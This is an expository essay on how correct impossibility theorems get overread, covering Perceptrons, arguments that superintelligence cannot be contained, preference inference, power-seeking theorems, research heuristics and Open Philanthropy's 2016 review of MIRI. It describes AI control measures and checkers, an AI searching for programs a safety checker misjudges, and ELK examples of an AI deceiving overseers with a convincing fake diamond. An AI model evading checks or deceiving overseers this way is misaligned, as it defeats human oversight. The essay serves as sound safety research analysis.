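The refutation of ETH changed what hundreds of conditional theorems are evidence for. A theorem can also mislead when its proof and assumptions are sound, if people take it to prove more than it does. The best-known example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. Its theorems about one simple kind of neural network are correct, but many people took them as a reason to give up on neural networks altogether, the technology behind today's leading AI models.

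### Parity, connectedness and the perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s to recognise patterns, such as shapes on a grid of black and white points. Its detectors each apply a fixed rule to some of the points and output 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each of these outputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights, and Rosenblatt's method always finds weights that work if any exist.

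Minsky and Papert showed that to compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points is odd, at least one detector has to look at the whole grid. Suppose each detector looks at no more than k of the n points. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are black, so the total averaged over all possible shuffles must also be on the right side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of black points. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer switches n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n. With two points, for example, the average would have to be low for no black points, high for one and low again for two, so it can't be a straight line.

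Detectors that each cover only a small region can't determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The proof uses figures made of three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one stroke goes up and the other goes down. If both go the same way, one line is left loose. No detector covers both ends, so the detectors' total is a left part plus a right part plus a constant. The totals for the two connected figures therefore add up to the same number as the totals for the two disconnected ones. This is a contradiction, because both connected figures have to be above the threshold and neither disconnected one can be. Detectors that can cover widely scattered points don't help much, because the number of points they need grows without limit as the grid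 gets bigger.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had already presented connectedness as a test case for the more general question of how much extra computation it takes to do a job in parallel rather than one step at a time. A step-by-step program can determine whether a figure is connected by tracing along it.

The theorems don't imply the larger claim that neural networks were a dead end, because they cover only perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and limited detectors. A network with another layer can find the parity of two points by computing "at least one is black" and "both are black" and subtracting the second from the first. More layers can then combine the results in pairs, so no unit needs more than two inputs.

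Minsky and Papert knew that such networks were powerful. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, they remark that one could build a universal computer entirely from units like the perceptron's. They had doubts about learning, because Rosenblatt's guarantee didn't extend to several layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but the full sentence, also on Quotewise, calls it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" that judgment. They even allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls their judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, but even if that is right, the mistake was in their guess and not in their mathematics.

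### How far the book caused the decline

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the usual account. The theorems were correct, but AI researchers interpreted them in a way that led the field to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran doubts that the theorems explain so much. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he used interviews with participants to study how the controversy reached "closure", the point at which one interpretation wins and the others lose their plausibility. He dates closure to the late 1960s and the reopening of the controversy to the late 1980s. In a 1996 article, he argued that the official interpretation, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit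 rules. Symbolic AI was acquiring its own institutions, funding and authority. Specialists still had considerable room to read the evidence differently.

Money is part of this story. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* reports that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff on how much more the defence agency ARPA spent on symbolic AI. Denicoff was at the US Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the popular version as a fairy tale in which two sisters compete for the fortune of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name), and he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill one of them.

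Olazaran's conclusion is somewhat less surprising given his method. He starts from the view that technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and so cannot cause it, and a study with that premise could hardly have found that the theorems settled the matter on their merits. But the dates provide some independent support for his conclusion. If the controversy was closing in the late 1960s, *Perceptrons*, published in 1969, came too late to have started the decline, although drafts had circulated since the middle of the decade.

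The book probably hastened a decline that had other causes. Neural networks lacked a good method for training several layers and had a better-funded rival. Correct theorems by prominent researchers then gave funders a respectable reason to stay away, though nobody can measure how much difference that made. Interest returned in the 1980s with back-propagation, which trains several layers but lacks the kind of guarantee that Rosenblatt's method had.

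### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no program can always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Suppose such a program, called Harm, existed. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T halts on I. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so Harm can't exist.

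To apply this to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its possible actions include an explicitly harmful one. They called a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They concluded that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

Press releases went further. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* made a similar claim in its title, but its text gave the narrower result about a single algorithm.

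The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. And if the problem is an AI that runs arbitrary programs, engineers could build one that doesn't.

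A checker could also approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, as long as its definition of harm is right. The theorem implies only that it will reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a checker by definition, because they require a control strategy to allow every harmless action as well as prevent every harmful one.

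Alfonseca and colleagues' best answer is that restricted programs would be too limited to matter. Formal verification works for highly restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they consider such restrictions unworkable for a superintelligence that would take the state of the world as its input and help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a serious point, since many of today's AI agents are useful because they write and run new code. But it is a prediction about engineering, and the theorem doesn't support it.

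In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide for every AI whether it is aligned. They propose a restricted class of AIs, built only from components that are proved safe and always halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so if its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L of them. The problem is then decidable, but checking every input is infeasible in practice, because a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has 2^8000 possible values.

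Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter that examines each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The filter doesn't have to predict whether the AI will ever try something harmful, but it does have to recognise harm, which they admit is the main difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof makes the harmful action an explicit command, so the theorem leaves out the problem of recognising harm, which may be the hardest part of containing a real AI.

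### The busy beaver example

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations, drawn from the busy beaver problem, has since turned out differently. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple model computers whose size is their number of internal states. One version asks for the most steps a machine of a given size can take before halting, if it starts with an empty memory. No algorithm can answer this for every size. In 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, and Alfonseca and colleagues argued that a superintelligent machine should be harder to judge than these.

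Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the value for five states is 47,176,870 steps. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. No single method can decide this for every machine, so they combined many limited methods and wrote individual proofs for the last 13 machines. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

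This supports the objection that a problem can be undecidable over all programs and still be decidable for many smaller classes. It is weaker support for optimism about AI. Predicting the behaviour of some six-state machines already seems to be a hard mathematical problem, and an AI model is vastly more complicated. On the other hand, engineers can choose which programs to build, while the busy beaver researchers had to deal with every machine of a given size, however awkward.

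### From no general test to no guarantee

Brcic and Yampolskiy survey dozens of such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) and are fairly careful about their limits. They mark some as unproven and others as proven only under narrow conditions. For example, they note that one proof that humans can't control a superior AI would also rule out controlling other people, or even oneself. They think control therefore needs a better definition.

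Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, although "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". The first claim doesn't follow from undecidability, which rules out a general test but not a proof about a particular system. They also give a better reason, which is that AI systems operate in a physical world whose basic laws we don't fully know. A proof about a program can't guarantee that its sensors work or that its model of the world is right. This reason applies just as much to bridges and aircraft, where engineers accept a very small risk.

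Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" and misalignment inevitable. They recommend a mixture of AI agents with different goals that keep each other in check. But even if nobody can test every system for alignment, some systems may be aligned, and people may be able to prove it. In the paper's experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, and open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. That may be relevant to the proposed mixture, but it isn't evidence that misalignment is inevitable. Nayebi, who also used the halting problem, drew the narrower conclusion that engineers should check safety over limited periods.

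### Preferences and irrationality

Some researchers hope that an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. A pair of p and R explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is what the person does in every situation.

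Every reward function R is part of some explanation of π, because some planner ignores R and produces π anyway. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows π completely. An earlier result then implies that whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, the AI's loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Suppose somebody loses a game of chess:

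| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Plans ahead but makes mistakes |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever they want |
| Perfectly successful | To make exactly these moves | Always does what they want most at that moment |
| Perfectly unsuccessful | To avoid exactly these moves | Always does what they want least at that moment |
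| Reversed | To lose | Plans like the ordinary player, but for the opposite of what they want |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the player's behaviour. The three explanations in the middle of the table contain little else, so no explanation can be much shorter than they are. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about the same length.

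Phrases like "much shorter" and "about as long" allow for a difference in length that depends on the programming language. Under the standard rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a 20-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about a million times as likely. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a simplicity prior makes winning and losing equally likely goals. But it also gives no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one.

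Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the ordinary explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Their informal statement of the theorem includes this claim, but they later label it a conjecture. It is plausible but unproven. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of human behaviour would have to quantify thousands of such biases. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake.

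Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't show that machines can't learn human values from behaviour, and they write that it is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. So they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and an AI could have such assumptions too.

A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies how much uncertainty about the reward remains under various assumptions about how people choose, and what happens when those assumptions are wrong. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is its value to them. If somebody chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, they must value tea about one unit more. This assumption fixes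 the planner, which rules out the reversed explanation. With some assumptions, observing people in several environments reduces the uncertainty, which it couldn't do in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting. But a wrong assumption can produce confident errors, such as using noisy rationality to conclude that a smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit prefers smoking.

Another option is not to look for a unique answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every picture of the world that fits an AI's behaviour so far, and works out which actions the AI might take in a new situation. If none of those actions is dangerous, nobody needs to know which picture the AI actually has. This also requires assumptions, because without any, no action could be ruled out.

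### Power-seeking theorems

Thorstad, whose objections to the shutdown theorems came up earlier, finds a similar gap in theorems that supposedly show that advanced AI will seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Some things, such as money, would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would in fact pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control.

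The danger depends on the third claim, but the theorems mostly support the first two. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that for any desirable reward function, changing which outcomes get which rewards produces many undesirable ones. Their theorem covers all possible reward functions, so to learn what is likely, one also has to know which of them engineers would choose and how well training would work.

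Thorstad's critique removes one argument that AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI will be safe. Engineers might well choose badly, and he agrees that someone could argue for this separately.

### How correct theorems come to support larger claims

One common mistake is to read a worst case as typical. Apart from machines that simply repeat themselves, a single family of techniques decided more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that Blanchard and colleagues had to settle. Similarly, the reward function that makes an AI's loss so large may be one that nobody has. The worst case does matter if something is looking for it. An AI that wanted to get past a checker might search for programs that the checker gets wrong, which is probably the best reason to take the containment theorem seriously.

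People also confuse "no method works for all systems" with "no method works for any system". A quick test is to apply the argument to a case where some method plainly works, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. An argument proves too much if it implies that nobody can predict what this program will do.

Summaries of a theorem can also leave out its requirement of perfection. In their preprint, also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claimed that containment is impossible. In the published version, they wrote "total containment" and added that the best one can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most people would be very happy with such a rate. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca extended the claim to human-level AI by asking whether it is possible to control a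 human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but societies function with much less control than that.

Finally, an expert's guess can seem more authoritative because it appears next to theorems. Minsky and Papert's remark about several layers is the clearest example, and Alfonseca and colleagues' dismissal of restricted programs is another. Such guesses deserve some weight, because people who have just proved something hard usually know the subject well. But they need their own evidence, and labelling them as guesses isn't always enough. Minsky and Papert called theirs an intuitive judgement and invited others to reject it, but people still came to think the book had proved it.

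## Rules for choosing a problem after a negative result

Someone who knows exactly what a theorem rules out still has to decide what to work on next. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt have proposed explicit rules for this. They had different kinds of work in mind, so a fair way to compare their rules is to ask what someone following each one would do right after a refutation.

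### Lakatos on repairing a conjecture

Lakatos's dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) is about a conjecture on solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. In the dialogue, a teacher presents Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof and the students attack it with odd solids, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016):

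| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a square tunnel drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

*Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations* (Downing, 2019) lists five responses from the dialogue. The first is one student's proposal to scrap the conjecture, and the other four are attempts to save it.

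The easiest repair is to exclude the counterexamples, for instance by restricting the conjecture to solids without tunnels. But this also excludes the drilled cube, which obeys the formula. Someone who keeps excluding cases ends up claiming only that the formula holds for the solids that satisfy it.

A better repair is to find the hidden lemma that the counterexample violates and add it as a condition. Cauchy's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, which is impossible with a picture frame. Requiring that a solid can be flattened this way explains why the frame is a counterexample, and anyone can check the condition on a new solid.

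The most ambitious repair changes the concept. Mathematicians began asking what V − E + F measures instead of which solids obey the formula. It equals 2(S − T) + R, where S is the number of separate surfaces, T the number of tunnels and R the number of holes in faces. This gives the right value for the first four solids in the table, including the drilled cube, where S = 1, T = 1 and R = 2. The joined tetrahedra still don't fit, but most people would now say they aren't a single polyhedron.

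Lakatos chooses how to repair a proof by looking at what the counterexample refutes. If it refutes the conclusion but none of the stated steps, the proof has a hidden assumption that needs to be found. If it refutes both the conclusion and a step, the failed step can become a condition of the theorem. If it refutes only a step, the conclusion may still be true and the proof needs a new step. This was the case with the false lemma about natural latents, and people were right to keep looking for another proof.

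Lakatos later proposed a test for whole research programmes in science. A programme is "progressive" if each change to its theories predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is "degenerating" if the changes only explain away earlier failures. Mathematics and philosophy don't predict observations, so for those fields he asked whether the problems people end up solving are at least as interesting as the original one. He complained that Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

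A researcher can apply much of this test to a single repair the next day by asking whether the repair implies anything about cases other than the one that prompted it. It may only be possible to judge a whole programme in hindsight. Indistinguishability obfuscation looked rather like Carnap's urns in 2007, before anyone could build or use it, but plainly no longer did by 2013.

Later evidence counted against one verdict of this kind that Lakatos had supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he helped Peter Urbach with a paper that called the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ scores a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain.

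Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If scientists must abandon every programme judged to be degenerating, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if the judgment doesn't oblige them to do anything, it is hardly different from letting them do as they like. Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to give advice, and that people could stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. That is honest, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether to stop.

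### Lynch on working in both directions

In distributed computing, separate programs called processes coordinate by sending messages or sharing memory. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys over a hundred proofs that some task in this field is impossible or requires at least a certain amount of resources. All of them rely on the limitation that a process that receives the same information in two situations must behave the same way in both, even if the situations require different behaviour.

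Lynch advises alternating between the impossibility proof and the algorithm, switching whenever one gets stuck. She gives two reasons. Her own intuitions about which would succeed were wrong about half the time, and failures on one side help the other. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm, and the gap in an impossibility proof may show what a working algorithm needs. For example, Lynch and her colleagues tried to prove that n processes can't share a resource fairly unless their shared variable has at least n possible values. With fewer values, the processes can't all record their presence. But studying why the proofs failed led them to a complicated algorithm that needs only about n/2 values.

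The best-known result of this approach is in Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process* (1985). They considered processes that must all settle on the same answer, 0 or 1. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take any length of time, and one process may stop without warning. They first guessed that a solution was possible, but then proved that every protocol has a possible run in which the processes never decide. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the paper settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

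The proof supposes that some protocol always works and follows it to the point of decision:

1. Some starting position leaves both answers possible. Otherwise, changing the processes' inputs one at a time would at some point switch the answer from a certain 0 to a certain 1. If the process whose input changed stops at the very beginning, the others can't notice the change, so they can't answer differently.
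2. The processes can't stay undecided forever, so at some point the delivery of a particular message settles the answer. It settles it one way if it comes before a certain other step and the opposite way if it comes after. The order can matter only if both events happen at the same process, so that process can determine the answer alone.
3. Suppose this process now goes silent. The others have to decide without it, but they can't tell whether it has already decided, or which way. Either answer might contradict it.

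Researchers could relax several of the theorem's assumptions. Michael Ben-Or and later Michael Rabin let the processes use random numbers. If three processes toss fair coins, for instance, all three match a quarter of the time, so repeated tosses will almost certainly produce a match eventually. The randomised protocols never produce conflicting decisions, and the probability that they run forever is zero. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer instead used partially synchronous systems, in which the protocol has to finish only if message delays stay within certain limits. If the delays exceed those limits, the processes may fail to decide, but they still won't disagree.

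The theorem was also useful to engineers. Lynch describes system designers who were surprised to learn that what they thought their system guaranteed was impossible. They continued the project, but were clearer about what it did guarantee.

After finding a counterexample to one algorithm, someone following Lynch would try to extend it to all algorithms. If they got stuck, they would use the obstacle to design the next algorithm. This is more definite than Lakatos's advice, but it requires an exact statement of the problem and of the permitted methods. Lynch also says that impossibility proofs are much easier in distributed computing than in most fields, because limited local knowledge is a powerful constraint. Complexity theorists have found no comparable constraint for P and NP, and agent foundations doesn't have one either, though even a failed attempt at an impossibility proof would force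 researchers to say precisely what they mean by an agent.

### Christiano on stories of failure

Christiano's method is meant for problems that nobody can yet state exactly. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for a way to train AI systems without producing one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm, tries to think of a plausible story in which it still produces such a system, and then revises or replaces the algorithm. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how convincing the story had to be, Christiano replied that he had "a pretty low bar" and treated a story as plausible until proven otherwise.

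*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a game between a builder and a breaker. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after different sequences of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would look fine, but to predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the replacement. The problem is to train a "reporter", an added part of the AI that answers questions about what the AI knows.

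The builder suggests training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also be honest about harder ones. The breaker points out that two different reporters would do perfectly in training. One translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. Nothing in the training rules out the second reporter, which will call the diamond safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

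The builder then suggests having a person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and label the results, since that person knows what really happened. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons with human concepts as well as possible. It would catch every trick a person could devise, but not one that relies on physics nobody understands.

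The builder's later proposals in the report also failed. *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to suggest strategies that would require a new counterexample to refute.

When Christiano finds a story in which an algorithm fails, he first tries to design an algorithm that handles it. If he can't, he adds detail to the story to see whether it still makes sense. In one story, an AI simulated the world at the level of atoms, which turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the difficulty returned when he gave the AI a simpler model built from concepts alien to people. If the stories hold up and he has no new ideas, he tries to combine them into an argument that the whole problem is unsolvable, which he would also count as a success.

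*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws mostly on conversations with Christiano, adds that after an impossibility result in a simplified model, the researcher should go back to the real problem and ask what the model left out. Suppose two cameras in a vault each show a diamond if the diamond is there (d) or if someone has hacked the cameras (h). Both cameras then report "d or h". Swapping d and h doesn't change either report, so no method can distinguish a real diamond from a hack in this model. The model leaves out, for instance, that a diamond and a hack have different causes.

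The same essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on what to do when a method depends on a property and a counterexample shows that the property can fail. Tao suggests taking the simplest counterexample and trying to prove the original theorem for that case alone.

One objection to Christiano's method is that it may discard usable techniques. Training on human feedback fails his test because an AI could learn to make bad outcomes look good, although Christiano wrote that this was "far from certain" to happen. The test rules out a technique with a 1% chance of disaster just as it rules out one that is sure to fail.

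Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also argue that designing for the worst case may be easier than it sounds, because researchers can think through simple extreme examples much faster than they can run experiments. These arguments are a good defence of worst-case design as a way for theorists to choose problems, but it would be a poor way for engineers to choose what to use, and Christiano doesn't recommend it for that. He wants practical work to continue in parallel, and he and his colleagues expect some of the simple approaches to be useful in practice.

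More recent work at his former organisation, the Alignment Research Center, would treat the 1% method differently. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's internal structure, even if nobody has seen the model fail.

### Steinhardt on the order of the steps

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) considers projects with several uncertain steps that must all succeed, and recommends starting with the step most likely to end the project per unit of time. Work on the easiest step may be wasted if a harder one then fails.

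Suppose a proof needs two lemmas. One would take two weeks and has a 30% chance of working, and the other would take eight weeks and has an 80% chance. If the researcher finds out only at the end of each step whether it has worked, and stops after a failure, the expected times are:

- Two-week step first: 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 weeks
- Eight-week step first: 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6 weeks

The project has a 24% chance of success in either order, so starting with the eight-week step wastes 5.2 weeks on average.

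The steps can be ordered by dividing each one's chance of failure by its length and starting with the highest result. Here that gives 0.35 per week for the short step and 0.025 for the long one. Steinhardt warns that with many steps one would have to compare every possible order, but this shortcut makes that unnecessary.

If failure can become apparent at any moment during a step, Steinhardt uses a slightly different measure, ln(1/p)/T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time. The two measures can rank tasks differently. A half-hour task with a 90% chance of success comes before a four-hour task with a 40% chance under the first measure, but narrowly after it under the second. The difference rarely matters much because the probabilities are guesses.

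Steinhardt would ask why an attempt failed before trying a variation. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out within a couple of weeks. He also looks for quick ways to rule out a whole technique. If a technique would prove a false statement as easily as the one he wants, it can't be sound. The relativization barrier is an example of this reasoning.

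The evidence that the rule works is one person's experience. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project about every four months, though he says other changes helped too.

### Where the rules conflict

Steinhardt's calculation assumes that a failed step ends the project, while Lakatos thought that scientists often do well to continue after a refutation. Copernicus's theory implied that some stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory. Lakatos thought astronomers were right not to give up. If they had followed Steinhardt's rule strictly, they would have treated the missing shift as a failed step and stopped. To apply the rule sensibly, a researcher has to know whether the failed step was necessary, and Lakatos's search for hidden assumptions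 is meant to establish this.

The calculation also counts only the time a project takes, not what it might produce if it fails. The search that led Gentzen to natural deduction would have ranked last if it had been judged by its chance of reaching Hilbert's goal.

Christiano and Lynch would disagree about the consensus protocols that followed the 1985 theorem. It is easy to tell a plausible story in which message delays exceed the limits and the partially synchronous protocol never finishes. Christiano's method would reject the protocol unless its designers could justify an assumption about delays, and he adds assumptions only when he has run out of better ideas. In Lynch's field, researchers routinely try different assumptions. The assumption about delays passes Lakatos's test because it gave engineers a new guarantee for a large class of real networks, whereas an assumption that only ruled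 out one story of failure would not pass.

Researchers would also divide their time differently under each rule. After the lemma about natural latents failed, everyone following Lakatos's account would have looked for a replacement step. Under Lynch's rule, they would have split their effort about evenly between that search and trying to refute the theorem itself. Steinhardt's rule probably favours starting with a computer search for counterexamples, like those Gillen and Harwood ran, because it is quick and could have ended the project.

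The best order can also change when a tool makes one step faster, as AI models did for Lorell. If a tool cut the eight-week step in the earlier example to one working day (0.2 weeks) without changing its chance of success, doing that step first would take 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 weeks on average, compared with 2.06 for the other order. The researcher should then start with that step, even though it is more likely to work, because trying it takes so little time.

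## How funders, prizes and reviewers have judged partial results

Lynch, Christiano and Steinhardt wrote their rules for people choosing their own problems, but funders and prize judges have to compare other people's results, often without the background to follow every proof. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, made an unusually well-documented attempt at this when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

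### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, since the money would pay for more new staff. One paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about software that reasons about its own proofs. The other four results concerned logical uncertainty, which means assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check.

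Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers of MIRI's papers. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, also reviewed them. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed that result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

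The outside reviewers had to judge how new each result was, whether the argument held up, and what it added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. They also had to say how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and one suggested answer on the form was that a graduate student could do it in about a month. The advisers mainly had to judge whether the problem mattered for AI safety and how much the paper helped with it.

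Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave Open Philanthropy his odds on the outside reviews in advance. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published them afterwards:

| Paper | Soares's odds of a bad, middling or good response | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25%, 65%, 10% | The one outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
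| *Inductive Coherence* | 20%, 60%, 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35%, 57%, 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40%, 35%, 25% | Very mixed |

The first paper in the table is about programs that check their replacements, which then check their own replacements. It automates the construction of a tower of such checks, and each level requires assuming that one more extremely large infinite set exists. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Although this result did best in the table on difficulty, the two advisers who read the paper were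 less enthusiastic about its usefulness. One rated it about as promising as other AI safety research, and the other rated it "less promising than usual", mostly because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

*Asymptotic Convergence* was a typical weakened variant. A forecaster has to do as well as the best of several experts, but learns the right answers only after longer and longer delays. If the answer to question n arrives e^n steps late, the forecaster has seen only 13 answers after a million steps and can't tell which expert to follow, so the original goal is impossible. The paper then assumes that one expert always makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence, adds an assumption about how errors are scored, and aims to prove that a forecaster can eventually match that expert.

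Two outside experts reviewed the same paper. One called its impossibility result trivial but noted that nobody had published it before. This reviewer couldn't confirm the main theorem because its proof had gaps, but suspected the gaps were fixable with considerable effort. They thought an expert such as a junior professor could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. Asked the same question, the other reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

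Open Philanthropy judged the work overall to be "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. For example, MIRI had described early on, and in detail, the problem of giving AI the right values, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment, partly because the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, Christiano, was also the most optimistic.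 Even after a very thorough review, it conceded that one could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

### Two unimpressive papers and logical induction

Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. The first gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The second gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. MIRI was surprised that the simplest methods for these two tasks didn't work together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

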